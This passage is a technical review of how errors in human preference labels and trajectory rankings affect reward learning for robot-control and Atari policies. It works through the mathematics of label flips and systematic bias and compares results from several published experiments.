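For p = 0.2, this is 0.133 − 0.007, or 12.7%. For p = 1, it is 50%, as expected for a completely random order.

Sestini and colleagues simulated human error in TROFI's rankings by randomly swapping the positions of 20% of the ranked trajectories, which put only about 12.7% of the pairs in the wrong order. One of their two tests used halfcheetah's medium-expert log, where about half the runs come from an expert and half from a weaker policy. When a pair has one run from each half and only one of them is moved, the chance that it crosses the other is a quarter instead of a third. The share of these pairs in the wrong order is then half the share of runs moved, or about 10%. Among pairs from the same half, where the returns are closer, it was about 15%.

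The pair error rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. In their 2019 test of noisy rankings, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbours in a ranked list of nine hopper runs and counted the share of the 36 pairs that were in the wrong order. Five wrong pairs, or 14%, could come from five swaps of neighbours or from one swap of runs three places apart. Neighbour swaps mostly reverse runs of similar quality, but the single swap puts one run three places too high and another three places too low.

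Swaps also produce errors that bias the learned reward in the same direction. If the best of twelve runs is ranked last, 11 of the 66 pairs are wrong, and all 11 count against whatever is distinctive about that run. If only that run has a long, low stride, the reward model may learn that such a stride is bad. Eleven independent flips would be spread over many runs, and their effects would partly cancel.

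### Why independent flips do limited damage

Suppose run B is clearly better than run A, and each label has a chance e of being wrong. Let d be the predicted return of B minus that of A. With many labels for the pair, the average loss is

(1 − e) ln(1 + exp(−d)) + e ln(1 + exp(d)).

The slope of this loss is P − (1 − e), where P is the predicted probability that B wins. The loss is lowest when the slope is zero, which happens when P equals the share of correct labels. Solving for d gives

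d = ln((1 − e) / e).

| Flip rate | Fitted difference in return | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Grows without limit | 1 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 25 times |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The fitted difference in reward shrinks as the flip rate rises, but it keeps the right sign until half the labels are wrong. Scaling a reward function down by a constant factor doesn't change the best policy, so shrinkage alone does little harm. Some measures of accuracy still count it as an error. In its simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures error as the distance between the learned and true weights, divided by the size of the true weights. Halving every true weight gives an error of 50% on this measure, although the resulting reward function orders all policies correctly.

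Flips can also distort the reward's proportions. Take three runs, A, B and C, from worst to best, with a flip rate of 10% for every pair. Fitted on its own, each pair would give a reward difference of 2.20. All three differences can't be 2.20, however, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best fit to all three pairs puts neighbouring runs 1.63 apart and A and C 3.27 apart. The order is still right, but the sizes of the differences depend on the flip rate and how far apart the runs are in the ranking, rather than on their true returns.

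The learned returns can also keep longer lists of runs in the correct order. If every pair is compared equally often and the model can assign each run any return, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks runs by how many comparisons they win. With enough labels, a better run still wins more often than a worse one as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The correct order is not guaranteed when the model must compute returns from states and some pairs are compared much more often than others.

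The flip rate may also depend on how the clips are arranged. A person who tends to choose the left clip will make more mistakes when the better clip is on the right. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that this case reduces to one with equal flip rates, because swapping the two clips and reversing the label leaves the judgement unchanged. If the person errs on 5% of pairs in one arrangement and 15% in the other, randomizing the arrangement gives a flip rate of 10%.

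### The cost in labels

The last column of the table comes from comparing a real pattern with chance variation. Suppose faster runs tend to be better, and the difference in speed has a correlation of 0.2 with correct labels. Flips reverse a share e of the labels, which reduces the correlation to 0.2 × (1 − 2e). In n labels, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For the real pattern to exceed chance by two standard deviations, n must be at least

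( 2 / (0.2 × (1 − 2e)) )².

The number of labels required grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. If 100 labels are enough with no flips, 156 are needed at a flip rate of 10%, 278 at 20% and 2,500 at 40%. Collecting more labels can therefore make up for moderate flip rates, but rates near one half require impractically many.

Reward learning can tolerate many random errors when the dataset is large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. The labels stayed fixed during training, so the errors could average out only across different comparisons. The results followed the same square-root-logarithmic trend as with noiseless labels, though less closely. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons. A ranking of twelve trajectories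 has far less redundancy, even after T-REX cuts the trajectories into snippets, because the snippets add label noise but no new judgements.

### Why a wrong label pulls harder

In a small dataset, each pair usually has just one label, so a wrong label isn't offset by correct labels of the same pair. The loss also gives a wrong label more weight than a correct one when the model predicts the true order. If the model predicts a difference of d in the true direction, the gradient weight for a wrong label is exp(d) times the weight for a correct one. This ratio is 2.7 for a difference of 1 (0.731 versus 0.269), 20 for a difference of 3, and 148 for a difference of 5.

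This imbalance also stops the fitted difference from growing. With a flip rate of 10%, there are nine correct labels for each wrong one. At a difference of 2.20, the wrong label pulls nine times as hard as each correct one, which balances the nine.

Suppose 100 different pairs are labelled and ten of the labels are wrong. Early in training, when the model predicts a difference of 1 in the true direction for every pair, the wrong labels account for 23% of the total gradient weight. If the predicted differences grow to 3, their share rises to 69%. By then, the model can reduce its loss most by memorising details of the mislabelled runs, such as an unusual starting posture. It may then assign high rewards to those details wherever they occur in the log.

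### Mistakes on near-ties and on obvious pairs

People are more likely to confuse runs of similar quality than to prefer a fall to a good run. The Stoc teacher imitates this by choosing its labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model's loss assumes the same formula, so with enough repeated labels the fitted differences in reward approach the true ones. If correct labels were instead flipped independently at a rate of 10%, the fitted differences for two pairs with true differences of 1 and 5 would both approach 2.20, and their relative size would be lost.

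*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies this kind of noise with a *temperature* T, which divides the difference in returns before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula. A simulated judge that labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 does so 75% of the time at T = 2. With unlimited labels, doubling T would halve the learned reward but wouldn't change how it orders policies. With limited labels, performance in the paper's small grid world was unaffected at T = 1.1 but fell at T = 2.

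The same person will therefore have different error rates on different logs. Halfcheetah's medium log is full of near-ties, while its medium-expert log has many more pairs that are easy to rank. An error rate measured on one log may be a poor estimate of the rate on the other, even if the person is equally careful with both.

Near-tie errors also do less harm, because a policy that imitates the slightly worse of two similar runs loses little return. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which concerns language models, describes noise concentrated on ambiguous pairs as more realistic than uniform noise. But a robustness test that uses only this kind of noise leaves out occasional serious mistakes, such as when a labeler misreads the instructions and chooses the clearly worse run. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* therefore simulates wrong labels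 on clear-cut comparisons separately from random flips and flips that depend on the options' features. Errors on clear-cut pairs are rarer, but they have the largest gradient weights once the reward model has learned the right order.

### Systematic errors teach another reward

Suppose a person always prefers the run with the more upright posture, and this agrees with true return on 70% of pairs, giving a pair error rate of 30%. About six times as many labels would make up for these errors if they were independent flips, but they all follow from the posture rule, so no number of labels would correct them. The reward model learns to reward posture, and increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 only makes the estimated weight on posture about ten times as precise. A policy trained on this reward may stand tall and barely move.

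Held-out labels don't reveal the problem, because the more harmful kind of error can give the better test result. With 30% independent flips, even the true reward function would agree with only 70% of the held-out labels, whereas under the posture rule, a reward model that measures posture could agree with all of them.

A perfectly consistent error can still partly average out. Suppose one 50-step clip shows 40 steps of stumbling and then ten of good hopping, while another shows 40 steps of good hopping and then ten of stumbling. If each good step earns 1, the true totals are 10 and 40. The Myopic teacher's weighted totals are 6.5 and 3.4, so it always prefers the clip with less good hopping. But a reward model that scores single states doesn't take a state's position in the clip as an input. If clips begin at random points in a run, good hopping is equally likely to fall early or late. Over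 many clips, good states still appear in the preferred clip more often than bad ones, and the teacher's bias acts largely like random noise.

When people rank whole runs, judging mostly by the last few seconds can cause systematic error, because certain states occur mainly at the end. A person who does this may penalise a long run for its final fall and overlook the excellent hopping before it. They would keep exaggerating how bad a fall is, however many runs they ranked. To check for systematic error, it helps to ask whether the cause of a mistake is associated with something the reward model can detect in the states.

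### People with different criteria

Yuan and colleagues distinguish one person who answers the same question differently at different times from several people who judge by different standards. Both produce conflicting labels, but only the inconsistent person is making a mistake by their own standard.

Suppose 70% of raters judge by speed and 30% by steadiness. When one run is faster and the other is steadier, the faster run gets 70% of the labels. A single reward model fitted to such a pair will tend towards a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of the faster run. When one run is both faster and steadier, all raters prefer it. The model therefore gives both qualities some weight, and the result may not match any rater's standard. If the raters split evenly, labels for the contested pairs look random, even though each rater is consistent.

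Collecting more labels makes the average more precise but doesn't show whether anyone wanted an average. It also makes the learned reward depend on the mix of raters, so recruiting more people who care about steadiness would change it.

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of rater variety by collecting the same number of labelled pairs from 10, 25, 50 or 100 crowdworkers. PrefMMT, which fits one reward model, performed worse on the D4RL robots as the pool grew. A version with four specialised parts, weighted differently for different trajectories, performed almost equally well at every pool size. The two were about equal with ten crowdworkers, but the specialised version led by 6.9 points with 100. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to crowdworkers' conflicting criteria. A larger pool may also contain more careless workers, however, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.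 The specialised model also doesn't take the rater's identity as an input, so it can't represent two people's opposite judgements of the same pair.

### The Adroit labels: noise or another criterion?

Wrong labels are hardest to interpret when the standard used to judge them is itself in doubt. Yang and colleagues compared human labels with the benchmark's reward on two logs of the Adroit pen task. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases on the log of human demonstrations and in 55% on the log that includes the output of a cloned policy. They call the labels exceptionally noisy and conclude that label quality is the main limit on the performance of their method, FB-PbRL, on this task.

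Each log has only 100 labelled pairs. If the labels were unrelated to the reward, they would contradict it in 50% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The two results are two standard deviations and one standard deviation above chance. Together, the logs contain 115 contradictions in 200 labels, and chance would produce a result at least this far from half about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the labels are worse than random, but very strong evidence against the idea that they follow the benchmark's reward with occasional errors, because a 10% flip rate would produce only about 20 contradictions.

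If the true error rate is above 50%, carelessness can't explain it, because a person who guesses every time is wrong only half the time. Something would have to link the labels to the reward in the wrong direction. The labellers may have used another criterion, or someone may have stored the labels in reverse order. Labels that are wrong 60% of the time would still be useful, because reversing them all would reduce the error rate to 40%.

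The labellers could plausibly have used a criterion other than the benchmark's reward. The labels were released with Preference Transformer, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes the labellers as domain experts who had specific criteria to follow. Kim and colleagues (2023) print the instructions for the hopper, walker, ant and robot-arm tasks, but not for the pen. Under the hopper instructions, a robot that lands unsteadily should be ranked lower, even if it travelled further. The benchmark rewards speed and survival and penalises effort, so a person who followed the instructions perfectly would sometimes contradict it.

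Kim and colleagues also found high rates of disagreement between their human labels and the benchmark's rewards, but interpreted them the opposite way. In one example, the reward is higher for an ant robot that is closer to the goal, but the human prefers the other robot because the closer one has flipped over. They conclude that the reward misses the context and that the human is right. A disagreement rate alone doesn't establish either interpretation.

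The pen policies' scores are also inconclusive. With these labels, FB-PbRL and DPPO (An and colleagues' method) both scored at least 70 on each log by the benchmark's own reward. The labels may contain useful information about the task that the reward totals of 100-step clips don't capture, or they may have made little difference. Sestini and colleagues report 99.1 for plain behaviour cloning on the cloned log, although their cloning scores for Adroit are higher than those published elsewhere.

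One could test these explanations by training the same method on the original labels, on reversed labels and on several random shuffles. If the scores were similar, the labels wouldn't matter. If the original labels did best, they would contain useful information despite contradicting the reward. If the reversed labels did best, it would be worth checking how the labels were stored.

Yang and colleagues compare the Adroit results with synthetic noise on another robot, where all the methods did worse as the noise rate approached 50%. But their procedure replaces a clear preference with either the opposite preference or a tie. If the two are equally likely and ties drop out of the loss, a stated noise rate of 20% leaves 11% of the remaining labels wrong, and a rate of 50% leaves 33% wrong, which is less than the 55% and 60% measured on Adroit.

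### Estimating the error rate without the truth

Someone who has no true reward can ask the same person to judge the same pairs twice. If each answer has an independent chance e of being wrong, the two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

If the answers agree 82% of the time, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.18, which gives e = 0.1. In general,

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

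A flip rate of 90% would produce the same agreement, so the method assumes that the person is right more often than wrong. It also needs a fair number of repeated pairs. If answers agree on 82% of 50 pairs, the 95% range for the flip rate is still roughly 4% to 17%.

Labeling every pair in a group separately gives another estimate of the error rate. If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one answer is wrong. If labels flip independently at rate e, a share e(1 − e) of triples form such a loop, or 9% when e is 10%. A sorted list never contains loops, because many of its comparisons are inferred from others rather than asked about. To estimate its error, the person can rank the same trajectories again from a different starting order. The formula above then uses the share of pairs on which the two lists agree.

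These estimates can be far too low:

- *The person remembers the first answer.* Repeating a mistake from memory raises the agreement without making the answers more accurate. Waiting a few days and mixing the repeated pairs with new ones reduces this effect.
- *The errors are systematic.* The person who always judges by posture agrees with themselves 100% of the time, so the estimated flip rate is zero, although 30% of the pairs are wrong.
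- *Some pairs are harder than others.* Suppose a person guesses on 20% of the pairs and is always right on the rest. The true error rate is 10%, but the two rounds agree 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of only 5.3%.

Asking different people avoids the problem of memory, but differences in their criteria then look like mistakes. Comparing how often people agree with themselves and with each other helps to separate differing criteria from mistakes. If people agree with their own earlier answers 95% of the time but with each other only 70% of the time, random slips explain little of the disagreement between them.

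Majority votes also rely on labelers making independent errors. For the 2019 Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues collected six labels per pair from paid workers and kept the most common answer, discarding pairs where the vote was tied or the most common answer was "not sure". Only 63% to 88% of the remaining answers were right, depending on the game. If the workers had erred independently and equally often on every pair, and never answered "not sure", each would have had to be wrong about 45% of the time in the worst game and 33% in the best. More likely, some pairs were too close to judge or misled most of the workers in the same way.

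## Experiments with partly wrong rankings

Researchers have studied ranking errors by adding them on purpose or by collecting labels from people, who make mistakes. They then measured the trained policies with the true reward. The results range from no visible loss to complete failure, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests. For example, a two-point drop is small on a task where a good reward adds fifty points to the score, but large where it adds only one.

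### Exchanging neighbours in a short ranking

In 2019, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbours in a ranked list of nine hopper runs and trained policies in the simulator, with nine trials at each error level. Performance declined gradually as errors increased, and they describe T-REX as relatively robust to errors in up to about 15% of pairs, or five of the 36. With the correct ranking, the policy covered 15.1 units of distance, compared with 3.7 for the best demonstration, so bad rewards could have lowered performance a lot.

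Swapping neighbours is a mild kind of error, however. Ranking the worst of nine runs above the best puts at least eight pairs (22%) in the wrong order, because each of the other seven runs must also be out of order with at least one of the two. A ranked list with only five wrong pairs therefore can't contain this mistake, but someone who labels pairs separately and carelessly gets 15% of them wrong could easily make it. The 15% limit applies to a person who confuses similar runs but gets the broad order right.

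### Labels from paid workers

Brown and colleagues also trained Atari policies from labels chosen by majority vote among their paid workers, who saw two demonstrations side by side with a short description of the game's goal. After the vote, 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs for each game had a usable label.

The paper's main text gives the accuracy of these labels as 63% to 88%, but its results for individual games list 58.6% for Enduro. The numbers of right and wrong labels in the table were calculated from each game's accuracy and label count. The last two columns give the scores of policies trained in the game, first with the correct ranking and then with the workers' labels.

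| Game | Right / wrong labels | Accuracy | Correct ranking | Workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 34 / 24 | 58.6% | 586.8 | 0.03 |
| Beam Rider | 34 / 20 | 63.0% | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Q\*bert | 44 / 14 | 75.9% | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Hero | 45 / 13 | 77.6% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 43 / 11 | 79.6% | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Seaquest | 45 / 11 | 80.4% | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 50 / 9 | 84.7% | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |
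| Breakout | 52 / 7 | 88.1% | 221.3 | 253.2 |

With the workers' labels, the policy beat the best demonstration in five of the seven games where it did so with the correct ranking. The exceptions were Enduro and Pong.

Label accuracy alone doesn't predict these outcomes. Beam Rider and Enduro both had 34 right labels, and Enduro had only four more wrong ones. Yet the Beam Rider policy did as well as one trained on a correct ranking, while the Enduro policy scored almost nothing. Pong's labels were much more accurate than Beam Rider's, but its policy's score fell by 11 points on a scale from −21 to 21.

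One possible reason is that the wrong labels fell on different kinds of pairs. If Beam Rider's 20 errors were mostly in pairs of similar runs, the reward model could still learn what separates good play from bad. The published results give only the accuracy for each game, so there is no way to check this.

The games also differ in how much help a learner needs. In Enduro, a policy trained on the true score earned nothing for its first 3,000 updates, so a partly misleading reward could easily leave a policy stuck at zero. In Pong, even the correct ranking produced a reward that favoured long games over winning, which left little room for further errors.

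Two other games, Hero and Q\*bert, provide almost no evidence about the effect of label noise. T-REX failed on Hero with either set of labels. On Q\*bert, it scored twice as high with the worse labels, possibly because the score depends more on learning to lure an enemy off the edge than on label quality.

Each score in the table comes from the best of three training runs, which can hide unreliable training. If noisy labels made half of all runs fail, the best of three would still succeed 87.5% of the time. Small differences, such as Beam Rider's 4% gain with worse labels, are probably due to chance.

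Brown and colleagues expected the workers' labeling accuracy to be a lower bound on what people can achieve, since the workers hadn't played the recorded games and some may have clicked at random to finish sooner. A game designer ranking a few runs of a familiar game would probably do better.

### Ranking by training time

A ranking can also come from the order in which a learner produced its runs, on the assumption that later runs are better. This needs no human judgement, but it ranks a run too high whenever the learner temporarily gets worse. Brown and colleagues tried it on the simulated robots, with several sets of demonstrations for each. The table gives the distance covered.

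| Demonstrations | Best demonstration | Ranked by true return | Ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| halfcheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| halfcheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

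Both kinds of ranking produced policies that beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets, and ranking by time did better than ranking by return in four. The largest losses that matter in practice were on hopper, where ranking by time reduced the distance by about 30% in two of the three sets. Ranking by time also made the results with 24 halfcheetah demonstrations much less consistent, with a standard deviation in distance of 57.4, compared with 3.8 for the correct ranking.

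The share of wrong pairs in these rankings is unknown, so the experiment can't show how much error T-REX tolerates. It suggests that errors caused by normal fluctuations in a learner's performance are fairly harmless. Ranking runs by their order in training could also work for D4RL's medium-replay logs, if they preserve that order. It would be useless for the medium and expert logs, because each comes from a fixed policy.

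### Swapped trajectories in TROFI's rankings

The T-REX policies learned by trial and error, so those results may not carry over to policies learned from a fixed log. Sestini and colleagues tested this offline case in 2025. They ranked 10% of the trajectories by true return and swapped 20% of those trajectories at random, which put about 13% of the pairs in the wrong order.

| Task | Score reported for the correct ranking | Score with swaps |
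|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 92.5 ± 0.8 | 90.0 ± 2.6 |
| 3D game | 34.5 ± 0.2 | 33.8 ± 0.3 |

The halfcheetah score of 92.5 comes from ranking half the log, while the test with swaps ranked only a tenth. Ranking a tenth of the log correctly gave 92.4, so the like-for-like loss is 2.4 points instead of 2.5. With five runs per condition, that loss is just under two standard errors, which leaves some doubt about whether the swaps had any effect.

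The swaps mattered less than the number of trajectories ranked. A correct ranking of the entire halfcheetah log gave a score of 82.3, almost eight points below the score from the small ranking with errors.

Ranking errors are also unusually easy to tolerate in this log because it mixes expert trajectories with much weaker ones. The ranked tenth contains about 100 of each. Even after the swaps, a typical expert trajectory ranks above roughly 90 of the 100 weaker ones. A reward model can guide training well by learning to tell the two policies apart, even if it learns nothing about the order within each group. Halfcheetah's medium log would be a harder test because it has many near-ties.

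In the 3D game, the swaps lowered the score by 0.7 points, just over half of the 1.3-point gap between the true reward and a constant one. The recovered share of that gap fell from 108% to 54%. The score with swaps is the same as for plain behaviour cloning, so the errors removed the ranking's whole advantage. On halfcheetah, the ranking with swaps still recovered 102% of a gap of 49 points.

Sestini and colleagues call the rankings with swaps "human-generated", but a program made the swaps and no person ranked anything. They tested only one level of error. The experiment shows that one method still worked with about 13% random errors on one favourable log. It doesn't show the error rate at which performance starts to fall, or what happens when a person makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

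### Extra flips on crowdsourced labels

In 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested several error levels, using comparisons of snippets instead of ranked trajectories. They started with 2,000 pairs labelled by 100 crowdworkers, then flipped a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels that weren't ties. For each level, they trained policies with IQL on six D4RL logs.

The table compares PrefMMT, PrefMoE (the version with four specialised parts) and RIME-offline, which sets aside labels that look suspicious. Each score is an average over the six logs.

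| Method | No extra flips | Average loss per extra 10% | 30% extra flips | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 6.8 | 57.0 | 74% |
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | 3.4 | about 74 | 88% |
| RIME-offline | 67.3 | 2.5 | 59.8 | 89% |

PrefMMT's lead over RIME-offline shrinks as the labels get worse, and Yuan and colleagues report that RIME-offline overtakes it when an extra 20% of labels are flipped. RIME-offline's score falls the least, but PrefMoE scores highest throughout. RIME-offline starts 17 points behind PrefMoE, partly because RIME-offline's reward model scores each step separately.

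That design makes RIME-offline the closest of the three to TROFI's reward model. With 30% extra flips, it scored 59.8, almost the same as the 60.7 a plain per-step model scored without extra flips. Filtering the labels therefore roughly offset the effect of the extra flips, although the two models also differ in other ways.

The percentages understate the total error rate, because the crowdworkers' labels already contained mistakes and disagreements. Suppose 85% of the original labels were right. Flipping 30% at random leaves

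0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 64%

of them right. The margin of right labels over wrong ones falls from 70 percentage points to 28. Flipping 30% of the labels always shrinks this margin to 40% of its previous size, whatever the original accuracy was. By the formula for independent flips, making up for that would take about six times as many labels.

Seen this way, even PrefMMT's loss of a quarter of its score is moderate. But a score can stay high despite wrong rankings because the reward has little effect on some of the logs. The experiment didn't include a control trained with a constant reward, so we can't tell how much this contributed.

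### Flips on a small set of expert labels

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* reports a similar test with far fewer labels. It uses sets of 100 to 500 human comparisons and flips 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that aren't ties. These rates are meant to match estimates that people mislabel between 5% and 38% of comparisons, although those estimates come from research on language models.

The table gives average scores over two hopper logs, two walker2d logs and two logs of a kitchen robot, with eight training runs per score. IQL trained with the true reward averaged 76.2.

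| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer, ignoring the worst-fitting labels | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

SARA, the paper's own method, rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred snippets as a group. Its average score barely changes until 40% of the labels are flipped. Preference Transformer's average doesn't drop when 10% are flipped, but it falls by almost ten points at 20%.

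In earlier tests, including B-Pref's, even a 10% error rate could hurt performance considerably. Policies in those tests learned by trial and error while the judge kept answering new questions. A wrong reward could therefore lead the policy to collect worse data, which the judge would then be asked about. A fixed log can't get worse in this way, which may explain some of the difference.

Results on individual logs are more erratic than the averages. On hopper's medium-expert log, DPPO scored 108.1 with no labels flipped, 100.3 with 10% flipped, 28.9 with 20% and 55.1 with 40%. The higher score at 40% can't be due to better labels. This log has only about 100 labels, so which ones are flipped probably matters as much as how many. If all eight runs used the same flipped labels, the variation between runs wouldn't show the effect of which labels were flipped.

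*Similarity as Reward Alignment* also measures the correlation between the learned rewards and the benchmark's rewards over all transitions in each log. For Preference Transformer, the table compares this correlation with the policy's score.

| Log | Measure | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d medium-expert | Score | 109.7 | 109.9 | 109.4 | 93.7 |
| | Correlation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
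| walker2d medium-replay | Score | 74.4 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 61.5 |
| | Correlation | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| hopper medium-expert | Score | 89.6 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 53.1 |
| | Correlation | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| hopper medium-replay | Score | 74.5 | 86.3 | 49.8 | 58.7 |
| | Correlation | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

On both walker2d logs, the reward model deteriorates well before the policy does. With 20% flips on the medium-expert log, the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.11, but the score hardly changes. This is less surprising given that Li and colleagues' IQL scored 106.2 on this log with zero rewards. With 40% flips, the score is 93.7, lower than the zero-reward score, which suggests that these labels were worse than no reward information.

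The hopper results are harder to explain because the correlation is close to zero even without flips, yet the score falls sharply as errors are added. Preference Transformer's history-dependent rewards may contain useful information that comparing single transitions misses, and the human judges' criteria differ somewhat from the benchmark's.

The kitchen logs contribute little to the decline in the averages. On one of them, Preference Transformer scored 50.9 with 40% of the labels flipped, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 44.9. This makes the benchmark a poor test of label quality. On the Adroit pen tasks, the scores of single episodes ranged from below 0 to 179, which makes moderate differences between methods very hard to detect.

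### Errors approaching one half

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL with 2,000 labelled pairs per task. They turned some of the corrupted labels into ties, so at their stated noise rate of 20%, only about 11% of the remaining preferences are wrong.

At that rate, the quadruped robot's average return had fallen gradually from 847 but was still above the best competing method's 631. The walker robot was less sensitive, and its performance dropped clearly only at 20%. The method and the number of labels were the same for both robots, so the task itself affects how many ranking errors a policy can tolerate.

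When Yang and colleagues raised the noise rate on the quadruped towards 50%, FB-PbRL's lead over DPPO shrank as both methods got worse.

A rough calculation shows how much information is left. At a stated rate of 50%, a quarter of the preferences become ties and drop out, and a third of the rest are wrong. The number of clean labels that would carry the same information is about

2,000 × 0.75 × (1 − 2/3)² = 167.

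At a stated rate of 20%, the same calculation gives about 1,090 clean labels. In a separate test on the quadruped, reducing the number of clean pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. If wrong labels only wasted information, a noise rate of 20% should have lowered performance very little. The visible decline at 20% suggests that they do additional harm, perhaps because training fits some of them. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tests chose their snippets differently.

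### Comparing the results

The table lists the main tests. Robot and game scores use different scales, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Test | Error | Without added errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, nine hopper runs | Neighbour swaps, up to about 15% of pairs wrong | 15.1 units of distance | Gradual decline |
| Brown and colleagues, eight Atari games | Workers' labels, 12% to 41% wrong | Beats best demonstration in 7 games | Beats it in 5 |
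| Brown and colleagues, eight sets of robot runs | Ranking by time, error rate unknown | Beats best demonstration in 7 sets | Beats it in 7 |
| Sestini and colleagues, halfcheetah | 20% of trajectories swapped, about 13% of pairs wrong | 92.4 | 90.0 |
| Sestini and colleagues, 3D game | The same | 34.5 | 33.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, PrefMMT | 30% extra flips on human labels | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, PrefMoE | The same | 84.3 | About 74 |
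| *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Preference Transformer | 20% extra flips on human labels | 76.8 | 67.0 |
| The same | 40% extra flips | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, quadruped | 20% of labels corrupted, about 11% wrong | 847 | Above 631 |

Three of these tests have an error level of "20%", which means about 13% wrong pairs in TROFI's rankings, about 11% in FB-PbRL's labels, and 20% on top of any human mistakes in the Preference Transformer test. The average loss is easiest to see in the Preference Transformer test. Some of the apparent difference in robustness between methods therefore comes from how much error they faced.

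The number of labels differs too. Flipping 20% of 100 labels leaves 80 unchanged, while flipping 20% of 2,000 leaves 1,600, so random errors can cancel out much more in the larger set. A ranking of twelve trajectories is closer to the smaller set because it gives only 66 pairs, and those pairs aren't independent.

Every deliberate error in the table is random, so none of the tests simulates a systematic error, such as always overrating upright runs. The crowdworkers and paid workers may have made systematic errors, but these experiments don't separate them from careless ones.

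Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based methods published between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested with people other than the researchers. In their own study, human ratings worked almost as well as simulated ones. However, they fitted each reward model to one person's ratings, so conflicts between people's criteria couldn't affect the model.

None of these experiments combines human rankings of whole trajectories with training from a fixed log, as TROFI proposes. The paid workers judged whole trajectories, but the policies learned by playing the game. The policies trained on crowdworkers' labels learned from fixed logs, but the workers compared snippets. TROFI's test used ranked trajectories and a fixed log, but no human judges. A direct test would ask several people to rank the same 50 or so trajectories from a log on which the reward matters,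 and would train a separate policy from each person's ranking. Comparing those policies with ones trained on the correct order, and on randomly swapped orders with the same share of wrong pairs, would show whether human mistakes do more damage than the random errors that researchers have used to imitate them.

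## Making the learning less sensitive to wrong rankings

Every remedy for wrong rankings relies on an assumption about how people make mistakes. For example, voting assumes that their mistakes are independent, and filtering assumes that a partly trained reward model assigns wrong labels a low probability. When the assumption is false, the remedy can waste labels or even remove correct ones.

### Repeated answers and voting

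If five people judge the same pair and each is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. The table lists the majority's accuracy for other cases.

| Accuracy of one answer | Three answers | Five answers | Nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Labeling new pairs often helps more than labeling the same pair several times and taking a majority vote. When 30% of labels are wrong, training needs about 6.3 times as many labels as it would with no errors. A five-way vote lowers the error rate to 16%, so training needs only 2.2 times as many pairs, but each pair takes five labels, which brings the total to 11 times as many labels. Voting makes more sense when there are few new pairs to label, as with twelve trajectories, or when one wrong label could misplace a trajectory during sorting.

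Keeping the vote count instead of only the winner also helps. A 3–2 vote can give the pair a target probability of 0.6, while a 5–0 vote gives it 1.

Voting can't remove mistakes that people share. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on most pairs, but on one pair in five an upright posture misleads them 70% of the time. A single answer is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of five people raises this to only 79%, and no number of voters can raise it above 81%. On the misleading pairs, the five-person vote increases the share of labels that favour the upright run from 70% to 84%, which makes it easier for the reward model to learn to reward upright posture.

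### A flip rate inside the loss

Let q be the probability that the reward model gives to the person's answer. The usual loss is −ln q. If the person presses the wrong key with probability e, the chance of seeing that answer is instead

(1 − e)q + e(1 − q),

and the loss becomes the negative logarithm of this expression. It can't exceed −ln e, so a single wrong label can no longer dominate training. The table shows how hard a wrong label pulls when the model predicts the true order.

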